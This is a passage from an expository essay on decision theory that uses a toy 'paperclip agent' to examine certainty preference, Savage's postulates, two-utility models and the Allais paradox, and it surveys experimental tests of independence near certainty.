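The usual way of measuring utility, by comparing sure amounts with gambles, hides a certainty preference. The agent that will give up 0.05 for certainty is indifferent between a sure 16 paperclips and the gamble between 9 and 25 when the chance of 25 is 52.5%. If the observer sets the utility of 9 at 0 and the utility of 25 at 1, the observer therefore records the utility of 16 as 0.525 instead of 0.5. That figure includes the value of certainty, so the observer will find no certainty preference in this choice.

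The definition of certainty preference avoids this because it uses utilities inferred only from gambles. For example, a half chance of 16 and a half chance of playing the gamble are both uncertain, so comparing them gives the 16 a utility of 0.5.

### A pair of choices that no utility function fits

Suppose that exactly one of three events will occur, with probabilities 0.5, 0.245 and 0.255. An observer offers the agent a choice between acts a and b, and separately a choice between a* and b*. The payments are in paperclips, and the last column gives the expected utility with the square-root function:

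| Act | First event (0.5) | Second event (0.245) | Third event (0.255) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 9 | 25 | 2.01 |
| a* | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| b* | 16 | 9 | 25 | 4.01 |

In the first choice, neither act has a certain outcome, so the agent picks b, which has the higher expected utility. In the second choice, a* yields 16 for certain, and its expected utility is 0.01 lower than the alternative's. The agent will give up as much as 0.05 of expected utility for certainty, so it picks a*.

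These two choices violate P2. They differ only in the outcome that both acts share on the first event (0 paperclips in one choice, 16 in the other), so under P2 an agent that prefers b to a must also prefer b* to a*.

A change of utility function can't rescue the agent this time. Let u be any utility function, and let the agent's probabilities for the three events be p, q and r. The first event contributes the same amount to the expected utilities of a and b, so if the agent picks b because of its higher expected utility, then

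q·u(9) + r·u(25) > (q + r)·u(16).

The first event also contributes equally to a* and b*. Picking a* therefore requires

q·u(9) + r·u(25) < (q + r)·u(16).

The two inequalities contradict each other for every u and for all values of p, q and r, so the contradiction remains even if the agent disagrees with the observer about the probabilities. This is the generality dvasya's fourth step was meant to provide.

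An agent that is merely cautious about paperclips passes the test. The ordinary paperclip agent picks b and b*. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of one more than the number of paperclips picks a, with an expected utility of 1.42 against 1.39 for b, and a*, with 2.83 against 2.81 for b*. Both times, it avoids the risk of ending up with only 9 paperclips. The fourth pattern, a and b*, also violates P2, but it would indicate a dislike of certainty.

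The combination of b and a* has the same structure as Allais's choices, which critics usually present as a reason to reject Savage's postulates. *On rereading Savage* (2021) instead uses Allais's choices to show what the postulates imply, and the three-event example does the same here. It shows which postulate a preference for certainty violates, but doesn't settle whether the agent or the postulate is at fault.

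### What continuity adds

The example would be simpler if the second and third events each had a probability of 0.25. Acts a and b would then have the same expected utility, and the agent would be indifferent between them while strictly preferring a* to b*. This contradicts P2, which requires the agent to be indifferent in both cases or in neither. But indifference is hard to detect from choices, and if the agent picks a, its two choices look like ordinary caution.

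The example avoids this by moving a probability of 0.005 from the event on which b pays 9 to the event on which it pays 25. The agent would rather have 25 paperclips than 9, so this small improvement makes it strictly prefer b to a. The change also improves b*, but P6 guarantees that the agent will still prefer a* if the improvement is small enough. The agent then has a strict preference in each choice, and these preferences conflict.

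This is the same continuity step that dvasya used in the 2012 argument, where it was supposed to show by itself that the agent was irrational. Here the contradiction comes from P2, and continuity turns a preference at equal expected utility into a reversal that an observer can see.

How small the improvement must be depends on the agent. Moving a probability of s from the 9 to the 25 makes b* better than a* by 2s in expected utility. An agent that will give up 0.05 of expected utility for certainty still picks a* as long as s is below 0.025. In the version in the table, an agent that would give up only 0.001 picks b and b* like the ordinary paperclip agent, so the test doesn't detect its certainty preference. To detect it, the observer would need s below 0.0005. No single version of the test works for every agent, but for any given certainty preference, some version will reveal it.

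P6, the continuity postulate, also rules out one sort of agent directly. Suppose an agent ranks gambles by their expected square root, even when one is almost certain to pay 16, and makes an exception only for complete certainty. It strictly prefers a sure 16 to an even chance of 9 or 25, though both have an expected utility of 4. Now let the first option pay 9 instead of 16 on an event with a probability of one in a million. That option is no longer certain and its expected utility falls to 3.999999, so the agent switches to the gamble. It would switch however improbable the event was, which P6 forbids. Dvasya's argument used P6 to improve the gamble, and this agent satisfies that part of the postulate but violates the part about making the preferred option worse. An agent whose attachment to the 16 faded gradually as the 16 became less certain could satisfy P6 in full and still violate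 P2.

### When the agent has to wait for the result

In one situation, an agent that maximises expected utility can seem to give something up for certainty. kilobug points out that you usually have to wait to find out whether you have won a gamble. Until then, you may have to make other decisions while knowing less about your situation than if you had taken the safe option.

In kilobug's example, an agent with square-root utility owns 9 paperclips. It can have 7 more for sure, or toss a coin for 18 more. The sure option leaves it with 16 paperclips and a utility of 4. The toss leaves it with 9 or 27, and an expected utility of about 4.10, so it should toss if no other bet follows. But the agent knows it will then be offered a second bet, in which it must give up 9 paperclips to enter and has a one-in-five chance of winning 100. This bet is worth taking if the agent owns 16 or 27 paperclips,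 but not if it owns only 9, because it would probably end up with none.

If the coin lands before the agent must decide about the second bet, the agent can choose the toss and enter the second bet only after winning. This gives an expected utility of about 4.28, against 4.19 for taking the sure 7 and then betting. If the coin will not land until the day after the decision, the toss gives 3.78 with the second bet and 4.10 without it. Taking the sure 7 and entering the second bet still gives 4.19, so the delay alone makes the sure 7 the better choice.

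The agent has maximised expected utility over the number of paperclips it will own after both bets, so it has broken no postulate. An observer who saw only the first decision would wrongly conclude that the agent had given up 0.10 of expected utility for certainty, because the observer would have left out the second bet.

The same mistake is possible in the three-event test. Of the four acts, only a* lets the agent know in advance how many paperclips it will get. If the agent has other decisions to make before it learns which event occurred, it might choose b and a* because a* makes planning easier. The table would then omit something the agent cares about, and the two choices need not violate P2. To rule this out, the observer should let the agent see which event occurred before it makes any other decisions.

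## Can certainty have a value of its own?

No single utility function fits an agent with a preference for certainty, but two might. In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) use one function, u, for gambles and another, v, for sure outcomes. The difference v(x) − u(x) is the value the agent places on certainty itself when the outcome is x. The model is simple and reproduces the Allais choices while departing very little from expected utility. Its serious drawback is that the agent will sometimes choose a sure outcome over a gamble that could not leave it worse off.

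### Two utility functions

A gamble is risky if it has at least two possible outcomes. In the model, a risky gamble is worth p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), a sure outcome x is worth v(x), and the agent picks whichever option is worth more.

Suppose that certainty adds 0.1 to the square-root agent's utility, so that u(x) = √x and v(x) = √x + 0.1. An even chance of 9 or 25 paperclips still has an expected utility of 4, but a sure 16 now has a utility of 4.1. An observer can measure u from the agent's choices among risky gambles, as before, and can then measure v(16) by finding a risky gamble that the agent considers exactly as good as a sure 16. The expected utility of that gamble equals v(16). One such gamble is a 55% chance of 25 and a 45% chance of 9, since 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 3 = 4.1.

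Diecidue and colleagues prove that an agent fits the model if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy independence when all the lotteries involved are risky, and satisfy a continuity condition that covers mixtures of risky gambles. Independence and continuity can both fail when a mixture includes a sure outcome. The agent violates P6 because it loses the whole 0.1 with even the smallest risk.

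If the bonus for certainty could depend on both the sure outcome and the gamble it is compared with, one could choose it to fit any preferences, even cyclical ones, and the model would predict nothing. Diecidue and colleagues let it depend only on the sure outcome.

### Why the bonus conflicts with dominance

This agent prefers a sure 16 paperclips to a gamble that pays 16 with probability 0.95 and 25 otherwise. It values the sure 16 at 4.1 and the gamble at only 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 4.05. Yet the gamble never pays less than 16 and might pay more. The gamble *stochastically dominates* the sure 16, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every outcome level and a higher chance for some. The agent breaks P3 here as well as P2, because it values the option less when the payment on an event with probability 0.05 rises from 16 to 25.

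A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem. If the gamble has a chance p of paying 25, it is worth 4 + p, so an agent refuses it whenever p is below the agent's bonus, even if that bonus is only 0.001. Diecidue and colleagues show that, in general, an agent that fits their model respects stochastic dominance only if it maximises expected utility, with v equal to u.

The proof begins with any outcome x for which there is a better outcome y. A gamble that pays y with probability p and x otherwise dominates a sure x, however small p is. An agent that respects dominance must prefer the gamble, so

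p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x) > v(x).

As p shrinks towards zero, the left side approaches u(x) while staying above v(x), so v(x) can't be greater than u(x), which means certainty adds nothing to the value of x.

It can't take anything away either. Suppose z is worse than x. A sure x dominates a gamble that pays z with probability p and x otherwise, so

v(x) > p·u(z) + (1 − p)·u(x).

As p shrinks, the right side approaches u(x), so v(x) can't be less than u(x). If some outcome is better than x and another is worse, v(x) must equal u(x).

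That leaves the best and worst outcomes, if they exist. If x is the best outcome, only the second argument applies, so v(x) could still be greater than u(x). But an agent that respects dominance already prefers the best outcome for sure to any gamble that might give a worse one, so we can lower v(x) to u(x) without changing any of its preferences. The same reasoning works for the worst outcome.

Diecidue and colleagues point out that the argument also works if the agent values risky gambles by most rules other than expected utility, including risk-weighted utility, as long as a gamble that is almost certain to pay x is worth almost u(x). The conflict comes from the jump in value at certainty.

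The theorem also covers agents that enjoy risk. Diecidue and colleagues describe people in casinos who bet the same stake on both odd and even. On a wheel numbered 0 to 36, one bet wins and the other loses unless the ball lands on zero, in which case both lose. With a stake of X on each, the gambler breaks even with probability 36/37 and loses 2X with probability 1/37. Not betting dominates betting on both. If the gambler values money at face value and the fun of gambling at one unit, the double bet is worth 1 − 2X/37, which is positive for any stake below 18.5.

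This may explain why economists wrote about a "utility of gambling" for over a century but almost never built a theory of it. Diecidue and colleagues suggest that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen a violation of dominance when they said that the concept led to a contradiction.

### Two ways to keep dominance

The roulette player can argue that the evening was worth the money. Some agents that accept less in exchange for certainty have a similar defence. Diecidue and colleagues mention that a gamble may require a contract to settle who gets what, and that the agent may have to wait before it can use the prize. It may also want to make its plans and then forget about small uncertain profits. Suppose the paperwork for a gamble lowers our agent's utility by 0.1 whatever the outcome. The gamble between 16 and 25 paperclips is then equivalent to one between 15.21 and 24.01. It no longer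 dominates a sure 16, because it will probably leave the agent slightly worse off. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would refuse it too.

Such costs are part of the outcomes, and kilobug's example of the delayed coin toss works in the same way. But the defence fails if there are no such costs, as when the agent gets its paperclips at once in either case and has no contract or plans at stake.

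The other solution is to give up transitivity, as Bleichrodt and Schmidt (2002) do in *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect*. Their agent also has two utility functions, but uses only one in each comparison. It values both options with v if either is a sure outcome, and with u if both are risky. Because it applies the same increasing function to both options, it never prefers a dominated one. For example, it takes the gamble between 16 and 25 over the sure 16.

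However, it can produce cyclic preferences. In Bleichrodt and Schmidt's example, restated here in paperclips, u is the number of paperclips and v is its square root. Let P be an even chance of 100 paperclips or none, and Q an even chance of 81 or 9.

- The agent prefers P to Q, because both are risky and their averages are 50 and 45.
- It prefers Q to a sure 30, because one option is now certain, and the average square root for Q is 6 while √30 is about 5.5.
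- It prefers a sure 30 to P, because the average square root for P is only 5.

Bleichrodt and Schmidt prove that excluding such cycles brings the agent back to expected utility if u and v rank outcomes alike. So an agent that treats certainty as a special category must give up either dominance or transitivity. Bleichrodt and Schmidt think their version describes people better, since hardly anyone picks an obviously dominated option, such as a sure 16 over "16 or 25". They don't recommend it as a standard of rationality, and they cite experimental evidence that people want to correct such cycles once someone points them out.

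### When the pull of certainty fades gradually

An agent can have a certainty preference without any jump. In Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva's *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (2015), the agent has several utility functions and is unsure which to use. It calculates a gamble's certainty equivalent under each function and values the gamble at the lowest. Someone might think, for example, that an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500, and so pay at most $3,500 for it. A sure $3,500 is worth $3,500 under every function, so the agent has no reason to be cautious about it.

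Two functions are enough to produce the pair of choices that no single utility function fits. Suppose an agent uses the square root together with −e^(−x/20), which is less cautious about ending up with nothing but more cautious about the difference between 9 and 25. For the four acts from the three-event test, the certainty equivalents in paperclips are:

| Act | Square root | −e^(−x/20) | Lowest |
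|---|---|---|---|
| a (half chance of 16, otherwise 0) | 4.00 | 6.44 | 4.00 |
| b (0, 9 or 25) | 4.04 | 6.31 | 4.04 |
| a* (16 for sure) | 16.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| b* (16, 9 or 25) | 16.08 | 15.80 | 15.80 |

The agent picks b and a*, which violates P2, but it respects dominance. For example, if a gamble pays 16 with probability 0.95 and 25 otherwise, both functions put its certainty equivalent above 16, so the agent accepts it. The agent's preferences are also continuous, because a tiny change in the probabilities changes the lowest certainty equivalent only slightly.

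This agent can violate independence, but only in one direction. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues keep a weaker axiom called *negative certainty independence*. If the agent likes a gamble at least as much as a sure amount, it must still do so after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The reasoning is that if a sure amount wasn't attractive enough when it was certain, losing its certainty can't make it more attractive. After mixing, the agent may therefore switch away from the sure amount but not towards it. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money, this axiom is equivalent to the rule of taking the lowest certainty equivalent.

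### Testing for a jump

The two kinds of model differ most when a gamble is nearly certain. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, tested this region with a method that compares gambles with other gambles. Take a gamble that pays a smaller prize X with probability p and a larger prize Y otherwise. Its *uncertainty equivalent* is the probability q at which the agent would be just as happy with a chance q of Y and nothing otherwise. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, expected utility requires

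q·u(Y) = p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(Y),

and dividing by u(Y) gives

q = 1 − p·(1 − u(X)/u(Y)).

The ratio u(X)/u(Y) is fixed, so q falls in a straight line as p rises, whatever the shape of the utility function. For the ordinary paperclip agent, with prizes of 16 and 25, the ratio is 4/5 and q = 1 − p/5, which gives 0.81 when p is 0.95 and 0.80 when p is 1. The agent with a bonus of 0.1 for certainty has the same q until p reaches 1, where q jumps to 4.1/5 = 0.82. A higher q means a more valuable option, so this agent values the sure 16 above the gamble with p = 0.95, which dominates it.

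Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of choice under risk, predicts instead that q falls more and more steeply as p approaches 1, because it holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities. Theories in which people dread disappointment predict a curve that flattens out and may turn upwards.

Andreoni and Sprenger recruited 76 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. The 24 tasks combined eight values of p, from 0.05 to 1, with three pairs of prizes ($10 and $30, $30 and $50, $10 and $50). In each task, the student went down a list in which the alternative gamble's chance of paying the larger prize rose from 5% to 99%, mostly in steps of five percentage points. The row where the student switched to the alternative gave q. One randomly chosen decision determined each student's cash payment.

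Up to p = 0.75, the averages lay close to a straight line. A statistical test detected a slight curve, but expected utility was a good approximation. At probabilities of 0.95 and above, the curve flattened, which is the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. Expected utility failed there for 29 of the 76 students (38%), who violated dominance at least once in the three comparisons between p = 0.95 and p = 1. The other 62% followed a straight line up to certainty.

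The same students also stated certainty equivalents for ordinary gambles. Their answers showed the familiar pattern that psychologists take as evidence that people distort probabilities. But the students who violated dominance more often at certainty were more cautious about gambles with a high chance of winning. Andreoni and Sprenger conclude that some of the apparent distortion comes from comparing every gamble with a sure amount.

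Andreoni and Sprenger favour a model with separate functions u and v as the simplest account of their data, but their averages only partly support it. For prizes of $10 and $30, the average q rose from 53.8% at p = 0.95 to 54.1% at p = 1. For $30 and $50 it fell from 76.7% to 75.1%, and for $10 and $50 from 56.5% to 52.4%. A general jump at certainty should have raised all three. The flattening near certainty could equally come from a gradual change. Andreoni and Sprenger concede in an earlier paper, *Certain and Uncertain Utility* (2009), that no finite set of choices can distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

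The violations were also indirect. Andreoni and Sprenger never asked students to choose between a sure $10 and a gamble between $10 and $30, and they expected fewer violations if they had. The best-known evidence for direct violations comes from a 2006 experiment by Gneezy, List and Wu, in which students offered more for a $50 bookstore voucher than other students did for an even chance of a $50 or a $100 voucher. Ahler and Sood reproduced this result in two larger surveys. It disappeared when they used money instead of vouchers or expressed the chances as frequencies, and it shrank when they reminded people that the gamble guaranteed at least the worse prize. Some of the original participants had probably misunderstood the gamble.

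### Random choice and reference points

Careless answers can also look like a taste for certainty. *Violence and Risk Preference* (Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues, 2014) reported a large "certainty premium" in Afghanistan. On a scale where receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving 450 afghanis has utility 1, participants' choices implied a utility of 0.26 for 150 afghanis when they chose between gambles, but 0.62 when the 150 was certain. Vieider (2016), in *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, noticed that 69% of the participants in the analysis had switched at the same row in both lists of choices, although that row meant very different attitudes to risk in each.

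Vieider repeated the experiment in rural Karnataka, India, with 1,089 people, 865 of whom played for real money. A third list contained only gambles, like the original uncertain list, but random answers would bias it in the opposite direction. In every list, people compared a chance p of 450 rupees with an alternative:

| Alternative | Utility of 150 if the person switches at p | Utility of 150 if p = 0.5 | Average with real money |
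|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 150 or 450 | 2p − 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 150 for sure | p | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Half chance of 150, otherwise nothing | 2p | 1 | 0.71 |

Someone who always switches near the middle of the list will seem to love risk in the top row and hate it in the bottom row. If certainty had a value of its own, the top and bottom rows should match, since neither has a sure outcome, and the middle row should be higher than both. Instead, the averages follow the order we would expect from random switching. FORRT's entry on *Violence and Risk Preference*, in an atlas of replications, lists Vieider's experiment as a failed replication. But Vieider reproduced the original gap between the two lists and disputed only its cause.

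Vieider found a second cause in the layout of the lists. When the sure amount stays fixed and only the probability varies, people may treat the sure amount as something they already have and the gamble's bad outcome as a loss. To test this, Vieider took the gamble each person had just accepted in place of a sure 150 rupees and asked for its certainty equivalent, using a list that varied the sure amount. The average was 236 rupees instead of 150.

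The reply needs some changes before it applies to Andreoni and Sprenger's students. Every task used the same range of probabilities, so a habit of switching near the middle would have affected p = 0.95 and p = 1 alike. Isolated slips are a bigger worry because, for prizes of $10 and $30, the straight line falls by only two or three points between those two tasks, about half a row on the list. Anyone who switched one row late could therefore appear to violate dominance. The violation rate was 4.3% across all comparisons away from certainty, against 17.5% for p = 0.95 and p = 1, but the lower figure includes many pairs of tasks that were too far apart for a small slip to reverse. Vieider's argument about reference points also applies, because only the tasks with p = 1 had a fixed sure amount. The 38% figure therefore probably overstates how many students valued certainty for itself.

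In *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2014) found that adding random error to a theory that assumes independence could not explain most individuals' departures from independence. Choice lists can also hide a preference for certainty. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that online workers chose a gamble over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list than when it stood alone.

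### Later tests near certainty

Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, asked 265 students to make 68 separate choices each, rather than using lists. They compared a sure $20 with 45 gambles over $10, $20 and $30, spread evenly over the possible probabilities. Earlier experimenters had mostly picked gambles that people were likely to refuse, which left little room for violations in the other direction. In the main treatment, Jain and Nielsen then mixed both options with a chance of getting $10.

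Students who had chosen the sure $20 reversed their preference in 15% of the mixed choices, compared with 39% for those who had chosen the gamble. Two thirds of all violations of independence were switches towards the safer option once it was no longer certain, which negative certainty independence rules out. The imbalance remained when Jain and Nielsen allowed for how close each choice was, so simple noise cannot fully explain it.

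They also replaced the sure $20 with a gamble that paid $20 with probability 0.9 and otherwise $10 or $30 with equal chances. If certainty caused most violations, removing it should have made them rare, but the rate fell only from 25% to 22%. This result is hard to reconcile with a model that has separate functions for gambles and sure outcomes, because such a model allows no violations once every option is risky.

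A sure outcome is also simple, and some people may value its simplicity more than its certainty. In *Simplicity and Risk*, Puri (2025) found that people demanded a larger premium for more complex gambles even when statistical features such as the average and the spread stayed the same. They also violated dominance more often as the gambles became more complex.

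## How often do people violate the sure-thing principle, and do they stand by it?

The best-known evidence that people violate the sure-thing principle comes from a pair of hypothetical choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1952. Researchers have run variants of them ever since. Many people choose as Allais predicted, although the rate depends heavily on the prizes and probabilities. Some, but not all, change their minds when they see that their choices conflict with the principle.

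### The Allais choices

Savage restated the choices in dollars. The first is between these two gambles:

- **Gamble 1:** $500,000 for certain.
- **Gamble 2:** a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between these:

- **Gamble 3:** an 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing.
- **Gamble 4:** a 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In the first choice, a chance at a larger fortune does not seem worth even a small risk of missing out on a certain one. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal, but Gamble 4's prize is five times as large.

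No utility function fits both preferences. Writing the prizes in millions, a preference for Gamble 1 requires

u(0.5) > 0.10u(2.5) + 0.89u(0.5) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0.5) from both sides leaves

0.11u(0.5) > 0.10u(2.5) + 0.01u(0).

A preference for Gamble 4 requires

0.10u(2.5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(0.5) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(2.5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(0.5).

This reverses the earlier inequality for any function u. An expected-utility maximiser who is very cautious about money picks Gambles 1 and 3, and a less cautious one picks 2 and 4.

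To see which postulate is at stake, imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each choice, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12–100. The choices differ only in what that shared payment is, and under P2 it should not matter. Economists call this the *common-consequence* form of the paradox, and it tests P2 directly when people see the tickets. The test is less direct when they see only probabilities because, as Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox*, they might then be violating the separate assumption that only overall probabilities matter.

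### The common-ratio form

Allais also proposed a second kind of test, in which all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a simple version in *Prospect Theory* (1979), with prizes in Israeli currency:

- **A:** 3,000 for certain, or **B:** an 80% chance of 4,000.
- **C:** a 25% chance of 3,000, or **D:** a 20% chance of 4,000.

C and D offer the same prizes as A and B, at a quarter of the probability. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, preferring A to B requires u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000), and preferring D to C requires 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

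This *common-ratio* form tests P2 less directly, because more changes between the choices than one shared payment. Suppose C pays 3,000 on tickets 1–25 and D pays 4,000 on tickets 1–20. By P2, someone who prefers D would rather have D's payments than C's on those 25 tickets, whatever the other 75 pay. A pays 3,000 on every ticket, so they can make the same swap on each block of 25 tickets in turn. Each swap is an improvement if they consider the tickets equally likely and do not care which ones win. Four swaps turn A into B, an 80% chance of 4,000. Anyone who prefers D to C should therefore prefer B to A.

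### Savage's correction and Allais's answer

Allais put his choices to Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Savage picked Gambles 1 and 4, which violated one of the postulates he had come to present. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how he changed his mind. He drew up the table of tickets and reasoned that if one of tickets 12–100 came up, his choice of gamble would make no difference. He therefore needed to consider only tickets 1–11, where both choices came down to whether to give up an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would keep the gift, so he stuck with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original choices.

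Savage admitted that it is odd to call a preference an error, and offered an analogy. A man buying a car is inclined to take it with a radio, which raises the price from $2,134.56 to $2,228.41, because the difference looks small next to the price of the car. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 to add a radio to a car he already owned.

Dietrich and colleagues object that Savage never explains why the second way of looking at the radio, or at the gambles, is the correct one. When we think of the gambles as probabilities, we tend to compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, which feels like no difference, but when we think of them as tickets, we tend to compare a 1% chance with none. P2 only requires the two choices to match, so Savage could have satisfied it just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2.

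His first step also assumes that the chances in a gamble cannot complement one another, which Allais denied. Allais thought someone might value an 11% chance of winning $500,000 differently when the other 89% also pays $500,000 than when it pays nothing. A very prudent person, he thought, could reasonably insist on certainty when it was available and go for the larger prize when it was not. In his view, rationality required only that people rank their options consistently, use objective probabilities where these exist, and respect stochastic dominance. To find out whether it required more, he proposed studying the choices of people who could be judged rational on independent grounds.

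Mongin concludes that Allais meant the paradox as an argument about how people should choose. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, says instead that Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly. He thinks the two sides failed to find common ground because Savage did not see axioms that way. The conference record supports Mongin. Most participants, including Paul Samuelson, who defended expected utility, already accepted that the theory described real people badly, and Allais told them that the only question was whether a rational person should follow it.

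### How common are the violations?

Allais polled acquaintances and students in 1952 but did not publish the results until 1979. Of the 101 sets of answers he analysed, 46% violated expected utility on the paradox. He had not chosen his respondents rigorously. Five small but more careful studies followed between 1968 and 1979. According to Mongin, the violation rates ranged from 27% to 61%, with most between 27% and 42%.

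The top figure comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who asked up to 72 students to choose between a sure 2,400 and a gamble that paid 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. The gamble's expected value is 2,409, only 9 more than the sure amount, and 82% took the sure amount. When Kahneman and Tversky removed the shared 66% chance of 2,400, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. They reported that 61% made both choices. If exactly the same people had answered both questions, at least 65% would have made both choices, so the three percentages can't all describe the same group, but the majority clearly reversed. In their common-ratio problem, 80% chose the sure 3,000, and 65% then chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

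These choices were about imaginary money. In 1979, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson systematically varied the prizes and probabilities and found that violations depended on the ratio between the prizes rather than on their absolute size. But they had only 19 participants, too few to settle whether large stakes make people more consistent.

MacCrimmon and Larsson also found violations when they replaced the sure option with certain kinds of gamble, so not every Allais-type violation comes from a preference for certainty. In Allais's own example, Gamble 1 is both the only certain option and the only one that always pays something. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2021), in *Is the Allais paradox due to appeal of certainty or aversion to zero?*, separated these two features by raising the shared payment to a larger prize. This made both options uncertain, but only one could pay nothing.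 They found a significant aversion to getting nothing and no significant preference for certainty.

The largest body of evidence concerns the common-ratio form. A 2023 survey by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 experimental designs with a total of 14,909 participants. On average, 67% of participants chose the sure payment over the riskier one, but only 48% chose the corresponding option when both chances of winning were reduced by the same factor. The share choosing the safer option fell in 79% of the designs.

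### Can random error produce the same pattern?

People often answer the same question differently a few minutes apart. Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that this inconsistency alone could produce a common-ratio effect in someone who has no reversed preference.

Suppose the paperclip agent makes mistakes, more often when two options are close in expected utility. A sure 16 paperclips has a utility of 4, and a 70% chance of 25 has an expected utility of 3.5. Suppose also that this difference of 0.5 is enough for the agent to choose the sure 16 in 88% of trials. If both chances are cut to a fifth, the agent chooses between a 20% chance of 16 and a 14% chance of 25, and the difference in expected utility falls to 0.1. Under a standard (logistic) model of error, it then picks the chance of 16 only 60% of the time. If its errors in the two choices are independent, it will show the Allais pattern in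 35% of trials and the opposite pattern in only 7%. An observer could easily mistake this for a preference for certainty.

The explanation doesn't work for the common-consequence form. If Gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 2, then Gamble 3 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 4 by the same amount. Errors that depend only on this difference should therefore be equally frequent in both choices. Errors could explain Allais's original pattern only if something else made them more common in one choice than in the other.

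In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) proposed using valuations instead of choices. They asked people what sure amount they considered as good as gamble B, and what amount, won with C's probability, they considered as good as gamble D. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. In experiments with 900 participants, they found no systematic common-ratio effect overall, although individuals differed a good deal. Participants whose valuations showed the effect were also more likely to show it in their choices.

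In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) first reply that the error model is a strange version of expected utility. It adds a separate error to each lottery, so the agent's preferences at any given moment almost never satisfy independence, and the agent may even choose a dominated lottery. If the randomness instead affects how much the agent wants each prize, its effect on a lottery's value shrinks along with the probabilities of the prizes. The agent then chooses A exactly as often as C, so any difference in the frequencies is evidence against expected utility.

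They also show that average valuations can mislead. Suppose the paperclip agent values an 80% chance of 25 paperclips, which has an expected utility of 4, and its estimate of that utility is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. It will name 9 or 25 paperclips, an average of 17. If both chances are halved, the agent has to say how many paperclips would make a 50% chance of getting them as good as a 40% chance of 25. It divides its estimate of the lottery's utility by 50%, which doubles an error of the same size, so it names 4 or 36, an average of 20. The averages differ in the direction of the common-ratio effect, although the agent's preferences satisfy independence. Counting how many people give a higher value in the second task avoids this problem, but that test can fail if a person's errors in the two tasks are correlated in certain ways.

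Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test of choices, which counts an effect only if the majority switches: at least half choose A and at most half choose C, and the two shares are not both exactly half. The error-prone paperclip agent counts as an expected-utility maximiser under this test, because it picks the 16 more than half the time in both choices. In Blavatskyy's survey, the majority switched in the Allais direction in 41% of the designs and in the opposite direction in 7%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, each kind of switch occurred 10% of the time.

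The majority test works well for one agent that chooses repeatedly, but it can give the wrong result for a mixed group. Suppose that 60 people in 100 have the mild preference described above, choosing A 88% of the time and C 60% of the time. The other 40 strongly prefer B and choose it almost every time, but when the chances shrink, they choose C by mistake 17% of the time. About 53 people then choose A and about 43 choose C, so the majority switches even though nobody's underlying preference has changed.

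McGranaghan and colleagues allow for such mixtures, and by their criterion most of the 143 designs are compatible with expected utility. But this criterion detects few violations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments with an error-prone agent that follows prospect theory, so its underlying preferences do reverse. McGranaghan and colleagues' criterion rejected expected utility in 3 of the experiments, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

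The studies disagree partly because earlier experimenters concentrated on combinations of prizes and probabilities where a reversal was likely, while McGranaghan and colleagues sampled more widely. Echenique and Tserenjigmid found that even an agent that follows prospect theory without error would reverse its choice in only 383 of 3,645 combinations. In the others, one option was usually too attractive for the change in probabilities to alter the choice. The older studies are therefore good evidence that reversals occur, but their rates are little guide to how often people violate independence in everyday decisions.

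### What people do when they see the conflict

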